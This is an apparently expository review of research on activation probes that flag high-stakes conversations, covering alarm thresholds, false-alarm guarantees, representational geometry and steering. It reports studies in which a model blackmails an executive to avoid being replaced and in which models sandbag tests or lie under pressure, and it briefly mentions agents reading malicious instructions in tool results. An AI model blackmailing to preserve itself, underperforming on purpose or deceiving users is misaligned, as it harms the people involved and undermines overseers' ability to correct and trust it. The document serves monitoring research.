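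The attention probe has an advantage because it reads the whole text before giving a score, while the other two can score a text as it arrives. Even so, the comparison shows that ordinary AUROC can be misleading. The new probe has the highest AUROC on each of the three models, at about 96 per cent, yet the attention probe does better when the false-alarm rate is kept low.

He and colleagues attribute the weak result to the loose definition of high stakes and to the short texts, which average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 in their data on chemical and biological weapons. The stretches also overlap, so a single alarming word can appear in up to 16 of them and raise all eight top scores by itself. In some texts, one passage should decide the result. A medical report may be high-stakes because of one line naming the operation, and on MT Samples the new probe scores about ten points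 below the attention probe for two of the three models.

### An audit of alarm thresholds

The false positive rates so far come from thresholds chosen after seeing the test results. In practice, an operator has to set the threshold beforehand, using other examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines how detectors perform under that condition, using McKenzie and colleagues' data among other data. It compares a classifier that uses only the text's words, a probe that uses only activations, and a combination of the two.

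| Classifier | AUROC | Detection, threshold set for 5% | Actual false alarms | Detection, threshold set for 10% | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.940 | 38% | 0.3% | 67% | 5.0% |
| Activations | 0.945 | 50% | 1.0% | 65% | 2.0% |
| Combined | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |

The combined classifier has an AUROC of 0.957 but misses more than a third of the high-stakes cases at the stricter threshold and about a quarter at the looser one. Gao had set a minimum of 80 per cent detection at both thresholds, and none of the classifiers reached it. That minimum is a project requirement, though, and some operators could accept less.

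The actual false alarm rates are far below the intended 5 and 10 per cent, so a lower threshold would catch more than the 64 and 74 per cent of cases detected here while staying within those limits.

The audit probably covers only medical reports from MT Samples. That dataset has exactly 302 high-stakes and 302 low-stakes test examples, and every rate in Gao's results for the stakes data is a multiple of 1/302. The confidence intervals also come from resampling medical specialties. MT Samples is the only dataset on which McKenzie and colleagues found good detection at a 1 per cent false positive rate, so detection on the other datasets may well be worse. Gao does not name the model whose activations the stakes probe uses, so it is hard to say whether a larger model would help.

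A probe that uses activations alone is not clearly better than a word classifier here. At the stricter threshold, the probe's detection rate is 12 percentage points higher, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −4 to 36, and the probe also raises more false alarms. At the looser threshold, its detection rate is 2 points lower. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that probes far outperform word classifiers, likely because McKenzie's team trained its word classifier on GPT-4o's messages, while Gao's classifier could probably learn medical vocabulary from other medical reports. For an operator with labelled examples from one narrow setting, a word classifier may be a serious alternative to a probe.

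Combining words and activations raises detection by 26 points over words alone at the stricter threshold (95 per cent interval 15 to 43) and by 8 points at the looser one, where the interval includes zero. Words and activations apparently lead to somewhat different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues concluded the same about probes and language-model monitors, although adding a prompted Gemma-3-1B made their probe much worse.

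### Why a 5 per cent threshold needs 59 safe cases

Gao's thresholds are strict because each comes with a guarantee. An operator who wants at most 5 per cent false alarms can score a sample of low-stakes cases and set the threshold at the highest score. If the sample is too small, it may contain no high-scoring cases, which would make the threshold too low.

To see how large the sample must be, consider the 5 per cent of safe cases that the probe scores highest. If the sample contains at least one of them, a threshold at the highest sampled score will produce no more than 5 per cent false alarms. Each sampled case has a 95 per cent chance of not being one of them, so the chance that *m* independent cases all miss this group is 0.95^*m*. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 per cent:

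0.95^58 ≈ 0.051 and 0.95^59 ≈ 0.048.

A 5 per cent threshold therefore needs at least 59 safe cases. By the same calculation, a 10 per cent threshold needs 29 and a 1 per cent threshold needs 299. The 43 low-stakes test conversations in MTS Dialog are too few even for the 5 per cent threshold.

Gao had 69 safe cases for the stakes data, so the 5 per cent threshold had to be the highest of the 69 scores. On average, a new safe case exceeds that score with probability 1/70, or 1.4 per cent. The 10 per cent threshold was the third-highest score, which new safe cases exceed 3/70 of the time, or 4.3 per cent. The combined classifier's low actual false-alarm rates of 0.7 and 2.3 per cent therefore result mostly from having few safe cases. With several hundred safe cases, the operator could get the same guarantee with a lower threshold and detect more.

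The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a probe that detects nothing can satisfy it. It also assumes that the safe cases used to set the threshold resemble those the monitor will later check. A threshold that a hospital sets using reports from its eye clinic, for example, may not hold in intensive care. In another of Gao's tests, which involved agents reading malicious instructions in tool results, a threshold set for a false alarm rate of 10 per cent produced a rate of about 19 per cent.

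### Repeated checks

A monitor often checks the same task more than once, for example after every message or before every action an agent takes. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a safe task has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40) and a 64 per cent chance in 20.

Checks on one conversation are rarely independent, because each includes most of the same text. With ten checks per task and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent per check, the rate per task could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if the checks always agreed, to 50 per cent, if no two ever raised a false alarm on the same task. Gao therefore recommends measuring the rate per task directly. An operator can do this by taking the highest score from each safe task and setting the threshold on those scores. Limiting the rate to 5 per cent requires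 at least 59 safe tasks, and ten checks on the same task count as only one task.

Gao's figures for the stakes data don't have this problem, since the classifiers check each text once. But the problem limits one obvious remedy for buried remarks, which is to score every message in a conversation separately. The traveller's chest pain would stand out better, but each harmless message could also trigger a false alarm. To keep the overall false positive rate at 5 per cent over ten independent checks, each check could have a rate of only about 0.5 per cent.

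### What activations can add to the text

When a combined classifier beats one that uses only words, it is tempting to conclude that the activations contain something the text does not. Gao gives a short argument against this. The monitored model is fixed, so the same text always produces the same activations. Anyone with the text and a copy of the model could compute them, and any rule for classifying activations is therefore also a rule for classifying texts, just a complicated one. In the notation of information theory,

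*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0,

where *Y* is the label, *A* the activations and *O* the text. Once the text is known, the activations provide no further information about the label.

The argument compares the activations with the best possible text classifier, which could use everything the model learned in training. A real word classifier is much weaker because it learns only from the words in its own training data, while the activations may reflect how dangerous an overdose of a particular sedative is. Gao's result shows that activations are useful in this way, at least when combined with words, but not that they contain information about the stakes that the best possible text classifier would lack.

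The argument also implies a limit on what better probes can achieve. If one trading assistant serves a student and another serves a firm about to place a large order, but both receive exactly the same text, their activations are identical and no probe can use them to tell the two cases apart.

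## Are irreversibility and the number of people affected represented separately?

A stakes probe outputs one number, so it may give 0.9 both to an irreversible mistake that affects one person and to a temporary fault that affects thousands. A system should ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible, while the temporary fault mostly calls for alerting someone quickly. Whether any probe could distinguish the two cases depends on how the model's activations represent them.

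No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. Some results come close, and they are easier to judge once we know what a positive result would look like.

### One deletion in four versions

Suppose a model that manages a company's storage is about to delete a folder. Four versions of this scenario differ only in whether one user or 10,000 users rely on the folder and whether a backup exists.

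In a simplified example, activations consist of only two numbers. If the model represents only how serious the deletion is overall, a missing backup and a large number of users would each move the activations by (0.5, 0.5). If it represents irreversibility and the number of people affected separately, a missing backup would move them by (1, 0) and a large number of users by (0, 1).

| Deletion | Single direction | Two directions | Stakes score |
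|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, one user | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| No backup, one user | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Backup, 10,000 users | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| No backup, 10,000 users | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |

The last column shows *w*·*a* for a stakes probe with *w* = (1, 1). The scores are the same under both hypotheses, so a stakes probe that works perfectly is no evidence for either. The hypotheses differ only in the two middle rows.

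### Decoding, removing and steering

Three tests could tell the hypotheses apart:

| Test | Single direction | Two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Decode each property while the other stays fixed | Seems to work, but fails when the properties conflict | Works in every comparison |
| Remove the direction for irreversibility | Number affected disappears too | Number affected remains |
| Steer along the direction for irreversibility | Both judgements change, or neither | Only the judgement about recovery changes |

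For the decoding test, a researcher trains one probe to detect a missing backup and another to detect a large number of users. If the model represents these features along two directions, a probe with *w* = (1, 0) outputs 1 when there is no backup and 0 when there is one, regardless of the number of users.

A probe can pass this test by measuring only overall seriousness. With one user, the deletion has a stakes score of 1 without a backup and 0 with one, and with 10,000 users the scores are 2 and 1. Such a probe therefore detects missing backups perfectly when each comparison holds the number of users fixed. Across all four cases, there are four ways to pair a deletion without a backup with one that has a backup. The probe ranks three of these pairs correctly and ties on the other, for an AUROC of 0.875.

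The two tied cases are a single user's folder without a backup and a shared folder with a backup. A probe for irreversibility should score the first higher, and a probe for the number of people affected should score the second higher. Both probes can succeed only if the activations for the two cases differ in a way that supports both rankings, so a study should report this comparison separately.

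A study should also test both probes, one for irreversibility and one for the number of people affected. Suppose a folder is lost, and each of its users loses one hour of work if a backup exists and 20 hours if it doesn't. The total loss is 1 or 20 hours for a folder with one user, and 10,000 or 200,000 hours for a folder shared by 10,000. The base-ten logarithms of these totals are 0, 1.3, 4 and 5.3. If the model represented only this logarithm, a probe could separate one user from 10,000 perfectly, since 4 and 5.3 are both larger than 0 and 1.3. But a probe for irreversibility would fail, because the shared folder with a backup would score far higher than the single user's folder without one. Decoding the number affected is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model represents it separately.

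The removal test deletes everything in the activations that lies along one direction. If *v* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new activations are

*a*′ = *a* − (*a*·*v*)*v*.

If there are two directions and *v* = (1, 0), the four vectors become (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). The number of users is still detectable from these vectors, but the missing backup is not. If there is only one direction, *v* is about (0.71, 0.71), and all four vectors become (0, 0).

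Two directions can be separate without being at right angles. If a large number of users moved the activations by (0.6, 0.8), removing the irreversibility direction, (1, 0), would leave (0, 0.8), and a probe could still detect the number of users. The removal may also be incomplete, because the model could represent a missing backup along several directions. The researcher should therefore train a new probe for irreversibility afterwards and check that it performs at chance.

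In the steering test, the researcher adds (1, 0) to the activations for the harmless case and asks the model whether the user could recover the files and how many people the deletion affects. If irreversibility and the number of people affected have separate directions, only the answer about recovery should change. But a negative result is hard to interpret, because the text still mentions a backup and the model may base its answer on that.

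A property can be decoded from a model's activations even when steering along the same directions usually fails. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that encode which larger group something belongs to, for example that Paris is part of France. They then tried to change the model's prediction by subtracting one group's direction and adding another's. For organisms in Qwen3-14B, the directions identified the right group 80 per cent of the time, but the intervention made the model prefer the intended new group in only 12 per cent of cases. Decoding irreversibility would therefore not show whether steering along the same direction also works.

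### What else differs between the four texts

The four texts differ in more than irreversibility and the number of people affected, so a probe could pass the decoding test by detecting something else.

The most obvious confound is the size of the numerals. A probe may learn to distinguish "10,000" from "one" without representing how many people the deletion affects. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a study of how language models handle geometric constraints, notes that high probe accuracy may reflect information already present in the input. A good control is to compare deleting "10,000 files that one user needs" with deleting "one file that 10,000 users need". Both phrases contain the same numerals, but only the second deletion affects many people. Some texts should also contain no numerals, such as one about a file that everyone in the company needs.

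Words such as "permanent", "irreversible" and "backup" cause a similar problem. A probe for irreversibility should distinguish "last night's backup succeeded" from "last night's backup failed". It should give a low score to a mention of a permanent marker, and to a case where there is no backup but the users can download the files again.

Severity is harder to control for, because a missing backup makes the loss worse as well as permanent. The researcher could compare a permanently lost shopping list with a thesis that takes two weeks to restore. A probe for irreversibility should score the shopping list higher, and a probe for severity should do the reverse.

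Finally, irreversibility and the number of people affected are associated with different topics, so a probe may detect the topic instead of the property. Texts about elections or water supplies often involve many people, while texts about surgery usually involve one patient and often something irreversible. A probe that detects the property itself should still work on payments after being trained on deletions. A bank may or may not be able to recall a transfer, and a mistake may affect one customer or a whole payroll.

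If a direction learned from deletions failed on payments, the model might still represent irreversibility there. Sakata and colleagues found that group membership occupies about 150 to 250 dimensions in models whose activation vectors have 3,000 to 5,000 numbers. The dimensions tend to differ between domains, such as places and organisms, although the structure within them is very similar. If models represent irreversibility like this, that direction could fail on payments even though a probe trained on payments would succeed. The researcher would need to train a probe in each domain before concluding that the information is missing.

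### The impact factors in the training data

Researchers could in principle train one probe on the "permanent harm" examples that McKenzie and colleagues generated and another on the "mass impact" examples. But McKenzie and colleagues don't report results separately for each impact factor.

Training on the two sets separately wouldn't answer the question either, because the messages in a pair differ in more than the impact factor. In the pair about coastal pollution and school compost, the impact factor was permanent harm. In GPT-4o's high-stakes message, the user asks how a coastal community can gather evidence before "irreversible damage" occurs, and mentions the community's livelihoods. The low-stakes message comes from an anxious teacher who wants to renew students' interest in composting. Besides permanence, the coastal message involves more people, a more severe harm and a crime, and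 it is about a different topic.

A probe trained on such pairs could learn any of these differences. It might also work on the "mass impact" examples because the model has a single direction for seriousness, because the permanent harms in the training examples also affected many people, or because both sets use alarming language. Poor performance on the "mass impact" examples would be more informative, but a difference in topics could also cause it.

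Many of the other factors aren't dimensions of stakes. "Financial consequences", with 357 examples, specifies what people could lose, but not how much or whether they could recover it. "Emotional or cognitive vulnerability" describes the person involved, whose loss may be large or small, permanent or temporary.

Answering the question would require GPT-4o to write sets of four messages like the four deletions, on many topics. Generating them should be quick, but it would be hard to check that the four messages in each set differ only in the intended ways.

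Research on human decisions offers a more systematic list of factors. In *Ethical Decision Making by Individuals in Organizations* (1991), the management scholar Thomas Jones proposed that an issue's "moral intensity" has six components: the magnitude of the consequences, social consensus about the act, the probability of the effect, how soon it occurs, how close the decision-maker feels to those affected, and how concentrated the effect is.

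In this theory, the number of people affected changes intensity in two opposite ways. More victims usually mean more total harm, which increases the magnitude. But if the total harm stays the same, more victims make the effect less concentrated, so a £1 million loss that ruins ten families is more intense than one that costs a million people £1 each. Irreversibility isn't one of the six components, though one could count it as part of the magnitude.

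The theory concerns people and makes no prediction about activations. But if a model has learned similar judgements from human writing, a direction for the number of people affected might not always raise the stakes score. Experimenters should therefore state whether they hold fixed the total harm or the harm to each person. The deletion example holds the harm to each person fixed, so the total grows with the number of users.

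### What calibration can show about magnitude

A probe might represent how high the stakes are without representing their parts, such as irreversibility and the number of people affected. McKenzie and colleagues' calibration curves seem relevant here. They show the average stakes rating that GPT-4o gave to conversations with similar probe scores. The finding that the probes tend to underestimate the stakes is based on these curves.

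But the team had removed all conversations rated from 4 to 7, so an average in that range comes from a mix of higher and lower ratings. Suppose ten conversations have a probe score of 0.4, and GPT-4o rated six of them 9 and the other four 2. The average rating is 6.2, or 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe score is too low on average, but no conversation has a rating near 6. The curve mainly shows how the mix of clearly high-stakes and clearly low-stakes conversations changes with the probe score. It doesn't show whether the probe gives a conversation rated 10 a higher score than one rated 8.

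The underestimation may also occur because unfamiliar texts lower all the scores by about the same amount before the sigmoid function converts them to probabilities. In the example, adding 0.73 to the constant *b* would raise the score from 0.4 to 0.58 without changing the ranking of the conversations. If this is the cause, changing the constant would correct the underestimation without a better representation of magnitude.

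Calibration was poorest on the Mental Health posts and the doctor–patient dialogues. McKenzie's team attributes the poor calibration on the dialogues to the small number of examples in each group. Most of the language-model monitors were also rather poorly calibrated, so the problem isn't specific to probes.

A better test would compare the probe's scores among conversations rated 8, 9 and 10, or change only the number of users in a text, from one to 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The Tylenol experiment on Claude came closer, but it varied only the severity of the danger to one person and measured emotion directions. Even if a stakes score rose smoothly with both severity and the number of people affected, it could still come from a single direction.

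### Why kinds of conversation are not dimensions of stakes

The most detailed geometric evidence comes from Checkervarty, and at first it seems to support separate representations. For each kind of conversation, such as clinical documents or tool use, the study computes one direction by subtracting the average activations of the low-stakes examples from those of the high-stakes examples.

Checkervarty summarises how much the directions differ with the participation ratio, an effective number of directions. For *K* directions of equal length, if each pair has the same cosine *c*, the usual formula gives

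participation ratio = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*c*²).

The ratio is 4 for four directions at right angles and 1 for four identical directions. Across the study's three concepts, it ranges from 3.4 to 4.0, so the four kinds of stakes have close to four effective directions.

But a stakes probe trained on one kind of conversation works well on the others. A small component shared by the directions could explain this. If the participation ratio is 3.4, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.24, which is consistent with such a component.

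Suppose high stakes move the activations by *d*₁ = (1, 2, 0) in chatbot conversations and by *d*₂ = (1, 0, 2) in clinical documents. The first entry is shared, and the others are specific to each kind. The cosine between the directions is only 1/5 = 0.2. If a classifier scores the clinical documents along *d*₁, the average high-stakes document still scores higher than the average low-stakes one, by

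*d*₁·*d*₂ / |*d*₁| = 1/√5 ≈ 0.45.

Whether this is enough depends on how much the scores vary within each class. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, then

AUROC = Φ(0.45 / (*s*√2)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With *s* = 0.2 the AUROC is about 0.94, and with *s* = 1 it is about 0.62.

These values of *s* are chosen to resemble Checkervarty's results. When Checkervarty used the direction from one kind to classify the others, the AUROC was 0.95 on generated examples but only 0.62 on real ones. Generated texts are probably more uniform, so a small shared component would be enough to separate them.

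Probes trained on one real kind reach an AUROC of 0.87 on the others, much better than these simple directions. This may be because training gives more weight to the shared component and less to features that vary within a kind for reasons unrelated to the stakes. In the example, a probe that used only the first entry would have a difference of 1 instead of 0.45.

None of this shows that irreversibility and the number of people affected have separate directions. Both are properties of the consequences, whereas kinds of conversation differ in setting and form of text. Both can therefore vary within one kind, as they do in the four versions of the deletion, which are all tool use. The activations could distinguish clinical documents from tool use while representing only overall seriousness within each. They could also represent irreversibility and number affected separately within every kind.

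The transfer results give a small clue about the shared component. A probe trained only on real doctor–patient dialogues averages an AUROC of 0.90 on the other three kinds. Nearly all of those dialogues presumably concern one patient, so the probe could learn little from them about the number of people affected. The shared component is therefore more likely to be severity or alarming language than the number of people. It could also be irreversibility, because a metastatic cancer is both severe and often irreversible.

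*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) studies records of agents using tools, which can be unsafe even if no single message is harmful. It reports that activations contain information about this kind of risk along a direction nearly at right angles to the one for harmful content. This is a closer parallel to separate dimensions of stakes than the difference between chatbot conversations and clinical documents, because the same record could have both properties. The result makes it more plausible that activations also represent different parts of stakes separately. But a record's risk may itself combine severity, irreversibility and number affected, and a right angle alone doesn't show what would happen if one direction were removed.

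### Utilities as a single score

Other evidence comes from models' preferences between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. They fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a normally distributed quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is then

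*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)).

If the means are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The team then trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance from a model's activations on the text of a single outcome. In larger models, the predicted utilities reproduced the model's choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Activations therefore contain information about how a model will rank very different outcomes, so they plausibly also contain a general measure of seriousness.

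Utility differs from stakes, though. The outcomes included receiving $500,000 and an asteroid devastating the Earth. A utility probe should put these at opposite ends of its scale, while a stakes probe might flag both. The probe also predicts only one average utility for each outcome, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents the number of people affected separately from the harm to each.

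Mazeika and colleagues did examine how utility changes with quantity. For *N* units of something, such as lives saved in a particular country, they fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

On this curve, going from one life to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 10,000. The curve often fit very well, although the team excluded cases where it fit poorly. The constants *a* and *b* depend on whose lives are at stake. For example, the team estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

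The logarithm matters for the design of a test. If total harm is the number of people multiplied by the harm to each, its logarithm is a sum of two terms:

ln(*N* × *h*) = ln *N* + ln *h*.

A model that represented both terms on a logarithmic scale could add them along a single direction to get the overall harm. It could also compute the total without keeping the terms separate in the layer that a probe reads. The utility curves fit both possibilities. They also come from GPT-4o's choices, while the probes were trained on other models' activations, so the curves don't show that any probe tracks the number of lives.

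*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also reports utilities that depend on number, but only weakly in some cases. For Qwen3.5-9B, saving two humans has a fitted utility of 2.27 and saving 60 has 2.91, so 30 times as many people adds 0.64. Saving 60 orcas has a utility of 1.95. Replacing the 60 humans with orcas thus changes the score by more than reducing their number to two. (These utilities are relative to the other outcomes in the comparison, so a negative one doesn't mean that the model considers saving a life bad.)

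Models' ratings of money can be even flatter. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine models rated how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose between £0.20 and £12. The ratings followed power curves with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37, so a tenfold increase in the amount multiplies the rating by about 1.02 to 2.3, depending on the curve.

Small sums of money may be a poor guide to how models respond to numbers of people, and ratings made in isolation may differ from direct comparisons. Still, if a stakes score were as flat as the flattest of these curves, increasing the number of affected users from one to 10,000 would raise it by only about 10 per cent. A researcher who found almost no difference might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the number of users, when it represents the number well but the number has little effect on the stakes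 score. The experiment should therefore test whether a probe can decode the number of users, as well as whether that number changes the stakes score.

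## Does the model act on the stakes it represents?

Suppose a stakes probe gives the nurse's question about a sedative a score of 0.95, and the model replies with a dose in millilitres without suggesting that the nurse check it. The probe has worked, but the information it detected had no visible effect on the reply.

### Why a good probe is not enough

Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed that a probe can easily learn something a model doesn't use. In what they called a control task, they gave every word a random label and trained probes to predict the labels from a model's activations. The model had never encountered these labels, so a probe that predicted them well must have learned them itself.

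A probe could accurately predict labels that have no effect on the model's replies. Suppose a researcher flips a coin for each topic in a stakes probe's synthetic training data and labels every message about pets 1, every message about sports 0, and so on. The model's replies don't depend on the coin flips, but a linear probe would probably still label new messages very accurately, because the activations reveal the topic and the probe only has to learn which label each topic got.

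Hewitt and Liang compared a probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on random ones. If a stakes probe reached 95 per cent on the real labels and 93 per cent on the random ones, the 95 per cent would be weak evidence that the model represents stakes. A large difference would be better evidence, but it wouldn't show whether the model uses that representation. Belinkov (2022) stressed this limitation in a review of research on probes.

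### Hazards that the replies miss

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like a real case of a model representing information it doesn't use. The study gave Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 400 short medical cases. Doctors had judged that 144 of them involved a hazard, such as an overdose or a risk of suicide. In its replies, the model flagged 65 of the hazards (45 per cent) and raised false alarms on 16 per cent of the harmless cases. A linear probe on the same model's activations had an AUROC of 0.982.

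The team calls this a gap of 53 percentage points, a figure it gets by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC. Comparing detection rates at the same false positive rate would be fairer. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, an AUROC of 0.982 corresponds to detecting about 97 per cent of hazards at a false positive rate of 16 per cent. So the gap is about as large as the team claims.

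A more serious worry is that the probe may be detecting who wrote the text, since doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only the doctors' writing would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Authorship can't explain the whole result, though. In about 11,200 of the 36,900 possible pairs of a hazard and a harmless case, both texts have the same origin, and the probe ranks only about 660 pairs wrongly in total. Even if all these errors were among the same-origin pairs, it would rank 94 per cent of those pairs correctly. The result is much less certain for real messages, which include only 12 hazards.

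The team also counted a hazard as recognised only if the reply contained certain words, such as those for emergencies, so it may have missed replies that gave sensible advice in other words.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the misses by changing the activations:

| Change to Qwen's activations | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Set 20 hazard-related features to the level typical of detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
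| Add a correction direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Add a correction direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Add a correction direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The correction direction runs from the average activations on missed hazards to the average on detected ones. At strength 1, it did no better than a random direction, which fixed seven misses. At strength 10, it fixed 15 more cases than it broke, which looks like a real effect. But these counts cover only hazards, so a change that made the model call everything urgent would also fix misses.

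Most of the misses remained after the correction, but this doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information the probe found. The correction direction had a cosine of only 0.50 with the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases, so Basu and colleagues may have pushed the activations the wrong way. Their results do show that an operator can't assume a model will warn a patient just because a probe on its activations detects the hazard.

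### Stakes and deception

The mixed relationship that McKenzie and colleagues found between GPT-4o's stakes ratings and deception by Llama-3.3-70B comes from five datasets, which produce deception in different ways:

| Dataset | Deceptive behaviour | Deception as the stakes rating rises |
|---|---|---|
| AI Liar | Misleading a user to reach a goal set in the instructions | Rises |
| Sandbagging | Deliberately doing badly on a test | Rises |
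| Roleplaying | Lying as a character who has a reason to lie | No clear relation |
| MASK | Giving a false answer under pressure | No clear relation |
| AI Audit | Not telling an auditor about a possible rule violation | Falls |

The comparison uses ratings of the text, not probe scores or any other measure of Llama's activations, so it can't show that the model represented the stakes or acted on them.

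The text itself may produce some of the correlation. In one AI Liar scenario, the model plays a salesperson who gets a reward for selling a T-shirt to a customer with a cotton allergy. The T-shirt contains cotton in the deceptive version but not in the honest one. The deceptive version is more dangerous for the customer, so GPT-4o could reasonably rate its stakes higher even if the stakes did not influence whether Llama lied.

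Similarly, on MASK, the stakes rating tracks whether a prompt puts pressure on the model much better than it tracks whether the model then lies. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may rate a prompt 9 or 10 because it detects the pressure to lie.

AI Audit gives the most encouraging result. Llama seems more likely to report a violation when it is more serious, as a model that responds to stakes should be. But serious violations are also easier to recognise as violations, so Llama might report them more often without weighing the consequences.

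Replacing the ratings with probe scores would not fix this alone. A model computes its activations from the text, so anything in the text that changes the reply could also change the probe's score, even if the reply doesn't depend on the direction the probe uses.

### Steering along a stakes direction

Steering avoids this problem because the text stays the same. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) steered Qwen2.5-7B as it wrote its replies. To get the steering direction, they subtracted the model's average activations on 50 low-stakes prompts from its average activations on 50 high-stakes prompts. They report that adding this direction made the replies more cautious and subtracting it made them more confident.

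The evidence for this consists of examples, which are not very convincing. When the prompt asked whether to go for a walk or stretch, the steered model gave careful advice about buying a laptop. In the example of steering in the opposite direction, the prompt was about quitting a job, but even the unsteered reply was about leaving an abusive partner. Steering clearly changed the text, but it's hard to say that it improved the model's judgement about stakes.

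Bajwa and Poesio (2026) run a more careful test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They took 1,500 messages of each class from McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic data and trained probes at layer 20 of 32. The best AUROC was 0.996 on new synthetic messages but only 0.774 on Anthropic HH-RLHF. They attribute the low score to the model's size, but this is probably not the whole explanation, since McKenzie and colleagues' probes on the same model averaged 0.887 over six datasets.

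For steering, they computed a new direction at each of layers 6 to 10, scaled so that a strength of 1 moves the average low-stakes activation to the average high-stakes one. They steered low-stakes texts and measured the effect in two ways.

The first measure uses a question that asks the model whether the text is high-stakes. Let *D* be the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The shift in the model's judgement is

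(*D*_steered − *D*_low) / (*D*_high − *D*_low),

where *D*_low and *D*_high are the averages for unsteered low-stakes and high-stakes texts. If these are −0.6 and 0.2, and steering raises the low-stakes average to −0.2, the shift is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A shift of 1 means that the model judges the steered low-stakes texts as it normally judges high-stakes ones.

For the second measure, the researchers steer the model while it writes a reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rates the reply from 1 to 10 on how seriously it treats the situation and, separately, on how coherent it is. Each average in the last two columns covers 24 replies.

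| Texts | Strength | Shift in judgement | Seriousness of replies | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −2 | −4.30 | 2.46 | 5.83 |
| Synthetic | 0 | 0 | 4.08 | 4.17 |
| Synthetic | 1 | 1.54 | 5.88 | 5.21 |
| Synthetic | 2 | 1.57 | 7.54 | 3.42 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | −2 | −0.08 | 1.58 | 7.21 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 6.21 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 1 | 0.72 | 1.92 | 5.79 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 2 | 1.34 | 2.38 | 3.92 |

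On synthetic messages, stronger steering makes the replies treat the situation as more serious. At a strength of 1, the replies lose no coherence, so the effect isn't just a byproduct of incoherent text. This is the best evidence so far that a direction related to stakes can influence what a model writes.

On real conversations, at a strength of 2, the model is more inclined to call a low-stakes conversation high-stakes than it normally is to call a high-stakes one high-stakes. Yet the seriousness of its replies rises by only 0.7 points out of 10, and their coherence drops sharply. So changing what the model would answer about the stakes need not change how it responds to the user.

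The seriousness rating also measures urgency, warnings and referrals to professionals, which differ from care. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's demonstrations, the steered model treats an ordinary message about a holiday as a life-threatening emergency. The nurse needs a correct dose and a reminder to check it, and an alarmed reply might contain neither. Nobody has compared the judge's ratings with human ratings.

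The steering may also change something other than what the probes detect. The probes use layer 20, while the steering happens at least ten layers earlier. Logistic regression detects best on real conversations, with the AUROC of 0.774, but steering along its direction at a strength of 2 shifts the model's judgement by only 0.32, compared with 1.34 for the difference between the averages shown in the table. That difference includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of messages on average, such as an alarmed tone, so some of its effect may come from the tone. Bajwa and Poesio didn't steer along random directions, which would have shown how much any steering of the same size changes the replies.

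Finally, Bajwa and Poesio steered only low-stakes texts. This can show that adding a stakes signal changes a reply, but not that the model normally relies on one. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the stakes direction while the model answers the nurse's question and see whether it stops suggesting a second check. They leave this kind of test to future work.

### Fear and situations

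The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 come close to linking the model's representation of stakes to its behavior. The "afraid" direction tracked the danger of the Tylenol dose, and in other situations Sofroniew and colleagues showed that steering along emotion directions changes what the model does.

In one experiment, an early version of the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced by another AI system and knows a secret about the executive responsible. Without steering, the model resorts to blackmail in 22 per cent of cases across a set of similar scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raises the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowers it. Steering away from "nervous" also raises the rate, perhaps because it makes the model hesitate less.

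Anthropic's summary of the work reports no steering experiment on the Tylenol question. An obvious test would be to suppress the "afraid" representation at a lethal dose and check whether the model still sends the user to a hospital. If it did, the rise in "afraid" would be a by-product of reading about an overdose, and the advice would depend on something else.

Peiris (2026) suggests in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the model may represent features of the situation, such as how constrained its options are and whether the consequences are reversible. On this account, emotion directions pick up some of these features because people describe situations in emotional language. Steering along those directions would then work only to the extent that the emotion and the situation occur together.

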